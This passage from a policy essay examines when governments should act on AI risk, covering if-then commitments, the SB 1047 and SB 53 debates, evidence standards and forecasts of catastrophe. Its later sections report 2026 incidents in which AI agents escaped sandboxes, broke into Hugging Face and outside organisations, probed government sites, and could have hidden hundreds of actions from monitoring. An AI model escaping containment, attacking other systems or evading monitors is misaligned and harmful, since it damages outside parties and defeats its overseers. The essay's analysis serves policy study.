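Planners can delay other measures until they have the evidence. The Dutch spread about 12 million cubic metres of sand along the coast each year to replace what the sea washes away, and they can adjust the amount within a few years. For defences that take decades to build, planners can cheaply make it possible to expand them later by reserving land or making the foundations strong enough to support a higher structure.

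The Delta Programme asked ten experts, known as the Signal Group, to watch for signposts, or changes that would affect the plan. A good signpost has to be measurable and reliable, give enough warning, and convince the officials who must act. Few signposts do all of this. Flood damage is convincing, but it comes late and depends partly on how much people have built behind the dikes. A trend should show up earlier in global sea level than in measurements on the Dutch coast, which are noisier.

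Haasnoot and colleagues suggest responding differently to weak and strong signals. They might call a trend strong if chance would produce it less than 5 percent of the time, and weak if the figure is up to 25 percent. A weak signal can justify research and preparation, while a large investment usually needs a strong one. But if a measure takes decades to carry out and being late would be disastrous, even waiting for a weak signal may be too risky. When the Signal Group warned that sea-level rise might accelerate, the Delta Programme commissioned more research and left its plan unchanged for the time being.

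### The same steps for an AI measure

Suppose a government wants to stop terrorists from using an AI model as an expert adviser on biological weapons. Existing protections reach their tipping point when a model becomes good enough to give that advice. For the sake of the example, assume that this will happen between 12 and 36 months from now and that tests will give eight months' warning. The government is considering three protections:

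| Measure | Lead time | Can it wait for the warning? |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict the model to approved users | 2 weeks | Yes |
| Build safeguards that users can't trick the model into ignoring | 6 months | Yes, if the decision takes no more than 2 months |
| Protect the model's weights from theft | 18 months | No |

The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can remove the model's safeguards, so keeping the model behind a website isn't enough if the company stores the weights carelessly.

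Work on protecting the weights has to start now, because it takes 18 months and a warning would give only eight. With an immediate start, the protection would be ready 18 months early if the dangerous ability arrived in 36 months, but six months late if it arrived in 12.

Unlike the Dutch, who can't postpone the tide, an AI company can postpone the danger it is preparing for. If its security isn't ready, it can stop training before the model acquires the dangerous ability, provided that its tests give enough warning and nobody else builds a model with that ability first.

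The government could also use weak and strong signals here. If a model answered biology questions as well as an expert, that might be enough to start work on the safeguards. To justify restricting access for a long time, officials might want an experiment in which novices attempt laboratory tasks with a harmless substitute for the pathogen, some with the model's help and some without. Such an experiment can take months, so the government might have to impose temporary restrictions before the result came in, which it could relax if the model turned out not to help.

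### Why people who disagree about timing can agree

A developer can make an if-then commitment, a promise in advance that if a model has a certain capability, the company will delay its release or development until certain protections are in place. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024).

His main example also concerns chemical and biological weapons. He imagines a malicious person with a college education, about $50,000 and six months to spare, but no relevant expertise. The trigger is a model that could give this person a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10 percent, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer could then deploy the model only if determined users would reliably fail to get such advice from it, and store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely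 to steal the weights. A developer that couldn't meet both conditions shouldn't even keep the model.

People can support this commitment without agreeing on when such a model will exist. Someone who expects it next year will expect the protections then too, while someone who doesn't expect it for decades can assume the commitment will require little more than regular tests.

A calculation shows how much they still have to agree on. Let p be the probability that the dangerous capability arrives during the period the commitment covers. Suppose the tests cost 1 point, the protections cost 20 points if the company has to use them, and they prevent a loss of 100 points if the danger is real. If the tests are always right, the commitment has a positive expected value when

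p × (100 − 20) > 1,

which holds for any p above 1.25 percent. An adviser who puts p at 5 percent and another who puts it at 60 percent should both support it. If the tests also raise a false alarm 10 percent of the time when there is no danger, the break-even probability rises to just under 4 percent, and both advisers should still agree.

Their agreement depends on the other numbers. An adviser who thinks the protections would sacrifice 20 points to prevent a loss of only 15 should reject the commitment at any probability. If-then commitments can avoid a dispute about timing, but not one about whether the capability would be dangerous or the protections worth having.

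A commitment also gives people inside a company something definite to prepare for. Testers know which ability to look for, and security staff can plan backwards from the date they expect it to appear. Karnofsky cites Anthropic's statement that several of its teams had to hire much faster to have a reasonable chance of being ready.

### Thresholds that are hard to define and easy to dispute

A threshold for AI capability is much harder to measure than a sea level. Nobody can run the ideal test of Karnofsky's trigger, which would require novices to make and release a real weapon. Most developers therefore use easier substitutes, such as questions about biology. A low score is good evidence that a model is far from the threshold, but a high score is weak evidence that the model has crossed it, because answering questions is easier than guiding someone through months of practical work.

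Tests can also understate or overstate a model's abilities. A model may do much better after someone changes the instructions or gives it extra tools, or it may do well only because it memorised similar questions during training. Karnofsky recommends a buffer, so that a company acts when tests suggest a model is close to the threshold. A wider buffer catches more dangerous models but also delays more harmless ones. Tests also become outdated. Sarma and colleagues report that models often reach the maximum scores on leading benchmarks within two years, after which those benchmarks can't measure further progress.

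People may disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. Mengesha and colleagues warn that such disputes can block joint action, as they have in climate negotiations. They add that AI developers have set substantially different thresholds and that outsiders have no reliable way to confirm when a model crosses one. In the worked example, a two-month dispute would use up all the spare time for the safeguards.

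*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that such disputes have already let developers pass the point where they should have stopped. It suggests that people in 2020 would have committed to a pause if AI showed what looked like deception or misalignment. Models have since shown such behaviour in tests, and the post calls for a pause until researchers know what protections would be appropriate. The post fairly warns that people can get used to things that would once have alarmed them. But someone choosing a threshold in hindsight can pick one that models have already crossed, and people in 2020 didn't know how much such behaviour in tests would matter outside them.

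Sarma and colleagues seem ambivalent about triggers. They recommend explicit triggers for reassessing policy but caution against "trip wires" that would set off a response automatically. They point out that AI systems have passed professional examinations and mastered tests designed to last for years, yet no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They also think the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully anticipate.

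This history is weaker evidence against automatic triggers than it looks, because governments hadn't promised to do anything when AI passed those examinations. It does show that a milestone alone won't produce a response. A government could make only the first step automatic. For example, a test result above a set level could stop a model's release for 30 days and start a public review. Ministers would keep their discretion, but they would then have to extend the delay or publish their reasons for ending it.

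A company that honours a commitment to pause may also lose customers and staff to a rival that keeps going. Karnofsky therefore accepts an escape clause in early voluntary commitments, which lets a company stop complying if a competitor without such a commitment is close to building more capable models. The clause protects careful companies from being overtaken, but it makes the commitment weakest under intense competition. He expects the approach to eventually need regulation and probably international coordination. In 2024 he thought rules based on tested commitments might be possible in about two years.

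Some risks don't suit triggers. Harm that builds up through many small incidents may never produce a clear moment to act, and nobody can write a trigger for a danger that nobody has thought of. A developer can't recall a model with public weights if a later test reveals a danger, so the trigger has to come before release. But Karnofsky notes that some risks might justify tighter security for a private model without justifying the loss of an open model's benefits.

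### What developers did at their own thresholds

By September 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all published commitments of this kind, and sixteen companies had promised to publish theirs by early 2025. OpenAI scored models as low, medium, high or critical in several risk categories. After accounting for its safeguards, it would release only models that scored medium or below and continue developing only those that scored high or below. Anthropic promised to pause development or release if it needed more time to put the required protections in place. Google DeepMind named dangerous levels of capability but would decide case by case which protections each level required.

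The commitments seem to have had some effect in 2025. Several developers added safeguards against biological misuse without waiting for proof of danger, as a commitment with a buffer requires. But these developers could still release their models, so the cases don't show whether a developer would give up a valuable product to keep a commitment.

Anthropic changed its promise before facing that choice in public. In February 2026, Semafor reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. The change resembles Karnofsky's escape clause, and there is a serious argument for it, since a pause by one careful company might only hand the lead to a less careful one. But governments can't count on this commitment during a close race, when they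 would probably need it most.

In August 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI couldn't rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had critical cybersecurity abilities, and that the company had paused internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter controls. On 1 September, according to Axios, OpenAI named Astra its first model to cross the critical threshold, the company's highest level of concern, and said that only a small group of testers would have access to its full cyber abilities. Two days later, OpenAI began releasing a restricted version to selected customers.

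Under OpenAI's 2024 rules, a critical score would have stopped further development. The release doesn't prove that the company broke its commitment, because those rules scored models after safeguards were applied and have since been revised. The threshold did lead to restrictions, but OpenAI itself decided that they were sufficient, and much depends on who makes that judgment.

OpenAI's broader pauses in training followed incidents. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* described another pause in September as the second in three months.

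News organisations gave different causes for OpenAI's September pause in frontier AI training. KQED's headline linked it to AI agents that had probed government websites. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) instead named a research model that had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. If OpenAI had published a trigger beforehand, outsiders could have checked which event met it.

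OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. During the pause, it tightened security, blocked internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. Some agents escaped and reached the internet through previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI says it repaired. It also says it found no easy way agents could have reached the internet while hiding their activity from its monitors.

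The pauses are good evidence that a leading developer can stop its most advanced training at short notice, but weaker evidence that it would stop for as long as necessary. Eleven days is enough to repair software, but a company that had to rebuild its data centres or wait for new research might need to stop for a year or more.

OpenAI also did not need anyone outside the company to agree before it resumed training. In a separate pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and the research group Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in the company's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times reported on 23 October that OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

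## Is it premature to act before harm is shown?

Many opponents of early AI regulation agree that AI could become very dangerous, but they object that if governments act before anyone has observed the harm, they will restrict a useful technology based on guesses. This objection helped defeat SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. It would also have created a state board to oversee them. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

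### The case against SB 1047

SB 1047 selected models by the money and computing power used to train them. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it would apply strict standards to a large model's most basic functions without considering whether anyone used the model in a risky setting. He wanted rules informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis", meaning evidence about where AI's abilities were heading.

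Newsom wrote that California needed safety protocols and shouldn't wait for a major catastrophe. But he didn't say what evidence short of a catastrophe would be enough to justify acting.

Developments over the next nine months partly supported Newsom. Bommasani and colleagues, whose California report he requested around the time of the veto, describe how developers learned to improve a model by using more computing power when it answers a question, as well as when they train it. A law that looked only at training would miss that improvement, so the measure in SB 1047 was becoming less useful. But evidence of the dangers the bill was meant to address also grew. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists in one comparison, and Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the company's early-warning level for helping with major cyberattacks.

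Five days before the veto, 17 researchers published a more general version of the objection. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) argued that "highly committal policy" should meet a high standard of evidence, because a major law that misunderstands the risks may do more harm than good. They didn't define the term, but it would surely cover a ban on training large models and probably not a duty to report accidents.

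The statement also sets milestones, including a classification of AI risks and a blueprint that matches policy responses to conditions that may arise. These goals are sensible, but nobody could say when researchers had reached them. For example, a public database already classified AI risks before the statement appeared. A government that promises to act once the science is ready needs to say what "ready" means, or opponents can always ask for another study.

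The newsletter Transformer noted that many people who called for evidence-based policy also doubted that AI would ever pose catastrophic risks. Someone who considers a danger almost impossible may set a standard that no early evidence could meet, though these doubts don't make the demand for evidence wrong.

### Risk compared with existing technology

The 17 researchers wanted studies of marginal risk, the risk an AI system adds to what existing technology already makes possible. Suppose a would-be terrorist has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a biological weapon with textbooks and a search engine, and a 1.2 in 1,000 chance if he also has a chatbot. The marginal risk is 0.2 in 1,000. Reporting only the higher figure would overstate the chatbot's effect, because most of that risk existed without it.

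The comparison can also help identify a better remedy. If getting materials is the main obstacle for terrorists, screening orders for synthetic DNA would reduce the danger whether or not they use AI.

Some critics of regulation say governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand AI's marginal risks. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, making this argument. But nobody can measure the marginal risk of a model that doesn't exist yet, so a government that followed Casado's advice could never act in advance.

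The result also depends on the baseline. If every new model raises the terrorist's chance by 10 percent over the previous one, no single release adds much, but after ten releases the chance is 2.6 times what it was. Regulators should therefore compare new models with a fixed baseline, such as the technology of 2022, as well as with last year's models.

### Resilience as an alternative

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody can estimate the risks of AI properly, because there are no similar past cases to count and no precise model to calculate from. They conclude that the state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They have also worked out what a government could do instead of restricting AI.

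Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage when something goes wrong. A government can fund early-warning systems, help hospitals and power companies find flaws in their software, and hire more technical experts. Most of these measures would be useful even if Narayanan and Kapoor were wrong about AI.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, argues that a restriction needs a stronger justification if it is meant to prevent a harm nobody has demonstrated, if it burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or if officials bypass normal law-making to impose it. A government ban on releasing a model that criminals could misuse, for example, burdens the company and its honest customers.

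Narayanan and Kapoor's best historical case is encryption. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software because criminals could use it to hide their messages. After courts and officials rolled back the restrictions, encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. They also doubt that restrictions on AI would gain much time, since models that anyone can download are only months behind the best private ones.

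A few months could still be valuable if defenders use them to repair vulnerable software, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that testing models before release might help in this way. Resilience also works best against harms a society can recover from. It costs public money, which governments have been slow to provide. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the US federal government has taken no concrete action even on measures that both sides support. A government that rejects restrictions in favour of resilience but doesn't fund it has in effect chosen Wait.

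### Rules that outlast the technology

A law passed early may also lock in categories that soon make little sense. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a law that treats all AI in hiring as high-risk. It would impose the same duties on a program that rejects applicants as on one that only turns scanned CVs into text. They conclude that the rules should be flexible, not that governments should avoid regulation.

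David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why it is difficult to time regulation. When a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, they depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. A British royal commission in the early twentieth century thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. By the time planners understood congestion and exhaust fumes, people had already built their towns around cars.

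Both sides of the debate over SB 1047 can use Collingridge's dilemma. Opponents can say that the bill was written too early to know which harms would matter, and supporters can answer that California should act before AI is so entrenched that it is hard to control. Collingridge recommended making decisions that are easy to correct and monitoring their effects so that mistakes are found quickly. For AI, this could mean a law that expires after three years unless the legislature renews it. Bommasani and colleagues similarly recommend that governments be able to revise thresholds, and even replace the metrics they use.

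This advice also applies to companies. An early mistake about publishing a model's weights may be harder to correct than one in a law.

### Why the available evidence may mislead

Casper and colleagues agree that governments need evidence, but complain that companies hold much of it and may not want to share it. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft released Bing Chat, an AI assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause, so other developers and researchers learned little from the episode.

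Researchers also know more about harms that are easy to measure. It is much easier to check whether a model uses insults about an ethnic group than to discover that a model which never does so still associates some groups with less flattering words. Tests can also mislead. One review found that many tests meant to measure whether models are harmless mostly measured how capable the models were.

Rare disasters cause another problem, because there is no evidence of them until they happen. The space shuttle *Challenger* completed nine missions before it exploded in 1986, and those successes made engineers less attentive to warnings. An AI company with nine trouble-free releases could make the same mistake.

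Casper and colleagues also worry about who does the research. In 2023, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An analysis of 100 influential machine-learning papers found far more discussion of performance than of ethics or users' rights. Casper and colleagues add that five of the 17 people who wrote the 2024 statement had business ties it didn't disclose. The group later added a note that several members had unlisted affiliations, but didn't say what these were.

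Companies have used demands for evidence to delay regulation before. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer said climate science was too uncertain to justify drastic action. Casper and colleagues print both statements beside a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed SB 1047, and ask readers to guess which is which.

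The resemblance is a good reason to ask who benefits from delay, but it doesn't show that the AI critics are wrong. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, so the doctor was dismissing strong evidence. Nobody has comparable evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe. Bommasani and colleagues also discuss tobacco and oil companies, but say they aren't suggesting that AI companies have the same motives.

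Bias can also make AI look more dangerous than it is. A company may exaggerate its model's abilities to impress investors, and alarming incidents get more attention than uneventful uses. Bias is therefore a reason to collect better evidence, but it can't show how large the danger is.

### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues propose that governments use regulation to get the missing information. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In food regulation, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule, and requiring nutrition labels is a process rule. Lack of evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to introduce labels sooner, because labels provide information.

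They list 15 objectives for such evidence-seeking policy:

| Purpose | What governments would do or require |
|---|---|
| Public expertise | A public institute to study AI risks |
| Knowing which systems exist | Registration of frontier models, basic information about each model, and records of the computing power used |
| Finding risks | Assessments by the developer, assessments by independent experts, and monitoring after release |
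| Reducing risks | Plans to protect society, a description of security measures, and a record of any shutdown procedures |
| Making information useful | Access to the documents, comparison of developers' documents in court, labels on AI-generated content, protection for whistleblowers, and incident reports |

According to Casper and colleagues, in February 2025 the European Union fully met nine of these objectives and partly met another five. The UK and the US each fully met only one, by having a public AI institute. None of the seven jurisdictions they examined let courts compare one developer's documents with another's.

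That last objective addresses a perverse incentive. Lawyers often advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because an opponent could use the document in court. An engineer who notices a serious flaw may then be better off raising it only in conversation. If the law requires every developer to write down its risks and precautions, staying silent is no longer safe. And if a court can compare the documents, a developer that takes fewer precautions than its rivals has to explain why.

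Casper and colleagues consider two objections to their list. One is that the work would burden developers. They reply that process rules burden developers much less than bans do, and that the largest developers have already promised to do much of this work. This reply is persuasive about OpenAI or Google, but less so about a smaller company that has made no such promise.

The other objection is that information will lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded lawmakers, and that a democracy hardly needs protection from facts about the products it uses. That is mostly right, but lawmakers could still draw the wrong conclusion from incomplete facts. Incident reports record only failures. Fifty failures are alarming if companies used the system a thousand times, but much less so if they used it a billion times. In *The AI Regulation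 Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement* (November 2026), Esmer and Ozel call for a standardised and independently verified system to track AI's harms. Such a system would be more useful if it also recorded how much people use AI.

### What remains in dispute

The two camps agree more than their rhetoric suggests. In 2025 Rishi Bommasani and many of his co-authors published a new paper in *Science*. He explained in Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* that they wanted policy to help produce evidence faster, so that a lack of good evidence wouldn't paralyse governments. They recommended testing before release, more public disclosure, monitoring after release and legal protection for independent researchers. Casper and colleagues ask for much the same, and Narayanan and Kapoor also support transparency, incident reports and protection for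 whistleblowers.

Bommasani and colleagues also reject the idea that only observed harm counts as evidence. They point out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do terrible damage. Models, experiments and comparisons with other industries can all be evidence.

The camps still disagree about thresholds. The 2024 statement said that no solid evidence supported the computing-power thresholds in American and European rules. Casper and colleagues accept that computing power is a poor measure of danger, but think governments may have nothing better until they can evaluate models themselves. They are surely right that a badly chosen threshold does little harm if it triggers a duty to register, since a few companies would fill in forms unnecessarily. But the same mistake in a law that forbids training could prevent a useful model from being developed.

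Experts also haven't agreed on how strong the case for a restriction has to be, and waiting for them to settle the matter may not help. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) argues that AI scientists have no proper mechanism for forming a consensus on policy. Climate scientists have had one since 1988, when the United Nations set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Bommasani wants NeurIPS to take on this role for AI, though he recognises that the conference relies heavily on AI industry funding.

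### How much evidence is enough?

Philosophers of science call the danger of drawing the wrong conclusion from evidence *inductive risk*. In 1953 Richard Rudner argued that a scientist should be much surer that a drug is free of a lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects, because a mistake about the drug could kill people. The decision to stop testing therefore depends on both the evidence and how bad each possible mistake would be.

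Rudner's argument supports part of what Bommasani and his co-authors said in 2024, namely that a policy that would do great damage if it proved unnecessary should need stronger evidence. In the example with slow and rapid progress, Prepare is better than Wait once the chance of rapid progress exceeds 1 in 12, while Restrict is better than Prepare only above 1 in 2. But the evidence required should also fall as the harm from inaction grows. If rapid progress under Prepare caused a loss of 245 points instead of 45, Restrict would be better than Prepare once the chance of rapid progress exceeded 1 in 10, even though it would be just as large a commitment as before.

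Customary scientific standards can therefore be too strict for policy. Suppose an experiment tests whether a model helps novices with dangerous laboratory work. A result as strong as the one observed would occur 12 percent of the time if the model gave no help, and 60 percent of the time if it did. This result would not count as statistically significant in many journals, where the usual limit is 5 percent. But if experts had thought before the experiment that there was a 20 percent chance the model helped, they should now think the chance is about 56 percent (0.2 × 0.6 / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.12)). A government would be seriously mistaken to conclude from the lack of significance that the model was not dangerous.

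The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected that scientists could report such probabilities and leave the decision to others. That would help, but Heather Douglas showed in 2000 that judgements about error enter much earlier. In her main example, research on whether dioxins cause cancer, pathologists had to decide whether ambiguous spots on rats' livers were tumours, and different experts reached different counts from the same slides. Counting the doubtful spots risked a false alarm, while leaving them out risked missing a real danger.

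AI testers face similar choices. If a model completes nine of the ten steps in a cyberattack, they have to decide whether to record a failure or a near success. When a company tests its own model, a false alarm delays its product, while most of the harm from a missed danger falls on other people. Even honest staff may find it easier to record a failure. This is a strong reason for independent testing, whether or not a catastrophe is likely.

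### What is waiting worth?

Waiting can be valuable because a government may learn more before it has to commit. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed a choice between developing a wild area and preserving it. Because the damage from development can't be undone, only preserving the area leaves both options open. The chance to decide later with better information therefore has a value of its own, even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks.

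Opponents and supporters of AI regulation each think the other side is proposing the step that can't be undone. Opponents point to laws that no legislature gets round to repealing, while supporters point to a disaster or to a dangerous model that anyone can download.

The loss table shows when waiting is worthwhile. Leave out continued progress again, and let p be the probability of rapid progress. Suppose that if progress is rapid, a warning comes in time with probability q, and that a government which prepares after a timely warning does as well as one that prepared from the start. It then loses 45 points with a timely warning and 100 without one. The expected losses are:

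- **Wait for a warning:** p × [45q + 100(1 − q)] = p(100 − 55q)
- **Prepare now:** 5 + 40p, as before

Waiting is better when q is greater than (60p − 5) / 55p.

| Chance of rapid progress | Waiting is better if the chance of a timely warning is... |
|---|---|
| 5 percent | anything at all |
| 10 percent | above 0.18 |
| 20 percent | above 0.64 |
| 30 percent | above 0.79 |
| 50 percent | above 0.91 |

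Someone who puts the chance of rapid progress at 10 percent can reasonably wait even if a warning will probably come too late. At 30 percent, waiting makes sense only if the government is fairly confident of a timely warning. Two people can therefore disagree about whether regulation is premature solely because they disagree about how likely rapid progress is.

The calculation favours waiting because it assumes that late preparation works as well as early preparation. If late preparation saved only half as much, the chance of a warning needed to justify waiting would double to 36 percent when rapid progress has a 10 percent chance. When rapid progress has a 30 percent chance, waiting would be worse than acting early even if a warning were certain. Late preparation may be less effective for protecting a model's weights from theft, since the work can take longer than any warning allows.

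Waiting also saves less if the government will have to pay for the same preparations eventually. *Radical Optionality* assumes that a technology so important to national security will inevitably need some government oversight. Suppose half of the 5 points that Prepare loses under slow progress would be lost later anyway. Then, at a 10 percent chance of rapid progress, waiting would be justified only if the chance of a timely warning were above 0.59, instead of 0.18.

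People who fear premature regulation have a reason to support evidence-seeking rules, because such rules can make it safer to wait. Suppose the chance of rapid progress is 30 percent and the chance of a timely warning is 50 percent. Waiting then has an expected loss of 21.75 points, compared with 17 for preparing now. If a reporting law raised the chance of a warning to 85 percent and added half a point of loss, the expected loss from waiting would fall to about 16.5. The government could then reasonably put off the rest of its preparations, but without the law it should start them all now.

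### What the incidents of 2026 showed

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity test and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 1,200 AI agents found a message board and 700 of them joined the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken out of tests and entered the systems of three outside organisations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

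These incidents provide some of the evidence demanded. Before them, most evidence that people might lose control of AI systems came from laboratory studies and theory. The marginal risk over existing tools such as search engines is also easier to see, because those tools don't break into another company by themselves. But the incidents weren't catastrophes, and they happened during tests of hacking ability, so they are weak evidence of what agents would do in ordinary office work.

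These cases also weaken one argument against restricting developers. Narayanan and Kapoor object to rules that burden a company for crimes other people commit with its products, but here the companies themselves were running the agents. A rule that requires companies to secure their test environments puts the burden on those responsible.

The Hugging Face attack was also an early test of California's new law. Newsom signed the law, SB 53, in 2025, a year after the veto. It was a narrower bill, consisting mostly of process rules. Since January 2026, large developers have had to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. CalMatters (2025) reported that developers must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they believe there is an imminent threat of death or injury. The law protects whistleblowers and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation.

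None of this forced OpenAI to disclose the attack. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the state's emergency office said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. LawAI concluded that other state laws arguably didn't require disclosure either, and that even a mandatory report would have contained very little information. The public learned the details from OpenAI and a group of outside investigators.

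Critics of early regulation can fairly say that lawmakers failed to foresee which incidents would matter. Even a rule designed to collect evidence depends on a guess about what will go wrong. But lawmakers kept SB 53 narrow partly in response to these critics' objections. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, considers the gap a mistake. A broader definition that included near misses and break-ins during testing would have brought in some unnecessary reports, but probably also a report of these hacks.

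In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Its proposal would require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose confidential information. OpenAI's request makes it harder to argue that such rules are too burdensome for a leading developer. But the proposal closely matches what happened to Hugging Face, and the next serious incident may be quite different.

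Even the information that developers do report may not reach independent researchers. According to the text of SB 53 reproduced by Counsel Stack, the emergency office must omit anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety from its reports to the legislature and the governor. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a full account of a software flaw could help attackers. The state could still let a few independent experts see the complete reports.

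LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* notes that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack to the European Commission's AI Office. LawAI doesn't treat this as proof that the European reporting duty works well, because the duty has important limits. It warns that companies may report too little, and cites as examples a May incident involving RubyGems, a site that distributes software, and a June breach of an Australian government health portal. Both came to light later than the Hugging Face attack.

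More evidence-seeking laws are coming. Tam's *United States*, a guide for companies that build or use AI, lists New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and an Illinois law that requires annual independent audits from 2028. The audits could fill a gap left by reporting, because an auditor can check whether a company is following its published safety plan. But a company could release several generations of models before the first audit.

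Federal bills that would require audits, testing and incident reports had not become law by November 2026. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) warned that members of the incoming Congress wanted heavy-handed regulation, and recommended light rules that address core concerns without sacrificing innovation. If those rules included a duty to report incidents, they could overlap a lot with what Casper and colleagues want.

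The US government has intervened even without a federal AI law. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. The White House reportedly also pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. The government lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations. Two legal scholars cited in the paper consider this approach less transparent, accountable and stable than ordinary law. If a legislature waits for better evidence, companies may therefore still face sudden restrictions, with less public explanation than a bill would have needed.

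## Are scenarios too poorly grounded to guide policy?

Someone can accept that governments must sometimes act early and still doubt that scenarios should guide those decisions. Critics argue that the probabilities assigned to the worst scenarios are guesses, that a detailed story persuades people more than it should, that whoever picks the scenarios can steer the result, and that publishing a scenario can change the events it describes.

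### Where do extinction probabilities come from?

People who work on AI safety often compare their "p(doom)", the probability they assign to AI causing a catastrophe such as human extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor criticized this practice in 2024 in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology. They reissued it there in 2026 because they thought such numbers were influencing public debate more than ever. In their new preface, they warn policymakers that these estimates, unlike almost every other numerical forecast, do not come from "a validated model or method".

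They argue that a forecaster can defend a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. One is to count similar cases, as a car insurer does. For extinction by AI, people have tried counting animal extinctions, past economic transformations and accidents with mass deaths. None of these is much help in predicting whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Counting deaths that AI has already caused doesn't help either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that there are too few for a reliable trend, and that any trend would describe today's AI, not the future systems that people fear.

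The forecaster can also calculate the probability from a theory, which works fairly well for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, and physics lets them estimate how often large ones occur and how large an asteroid must be to cause a global catastrophe. Nobody has a comparable theory of how technology, companies and governments will interact.

That leaves personal judgement. The months-long debate between AI experts and superforecasters was part of a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022. Their estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 were:

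| Group | A quarter gave this or less | Median | A quarter gave this or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

The AI experts' top figure is at least a hundred times the superforecasters' bottom figure. The tournament's report found that few participants changed their minds, although the organisers paid them for persuading others.

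Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters, F, who always gives the true probability of an event, and G, who does the same but never goes below 1 percent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, the two differ on only one question in a hundred, and then only slightly. A judge would need about a hundred million questions under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another, to be 95 percent sure that F would score better.

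This example makes exaggeration look harder to detect than it is. Suppose G gives a 1 percent chance to each of 300 unrelated dangers whose real chance is one in a million. Almost certainly none will happen, but if G's estimates were right, the chance of that would be only about 5 percent. A few hundred well-chosen questions could therefore reveal that G exaggerates. They still wouldn't show that G is wrong about AI, because AI is a very different subject.

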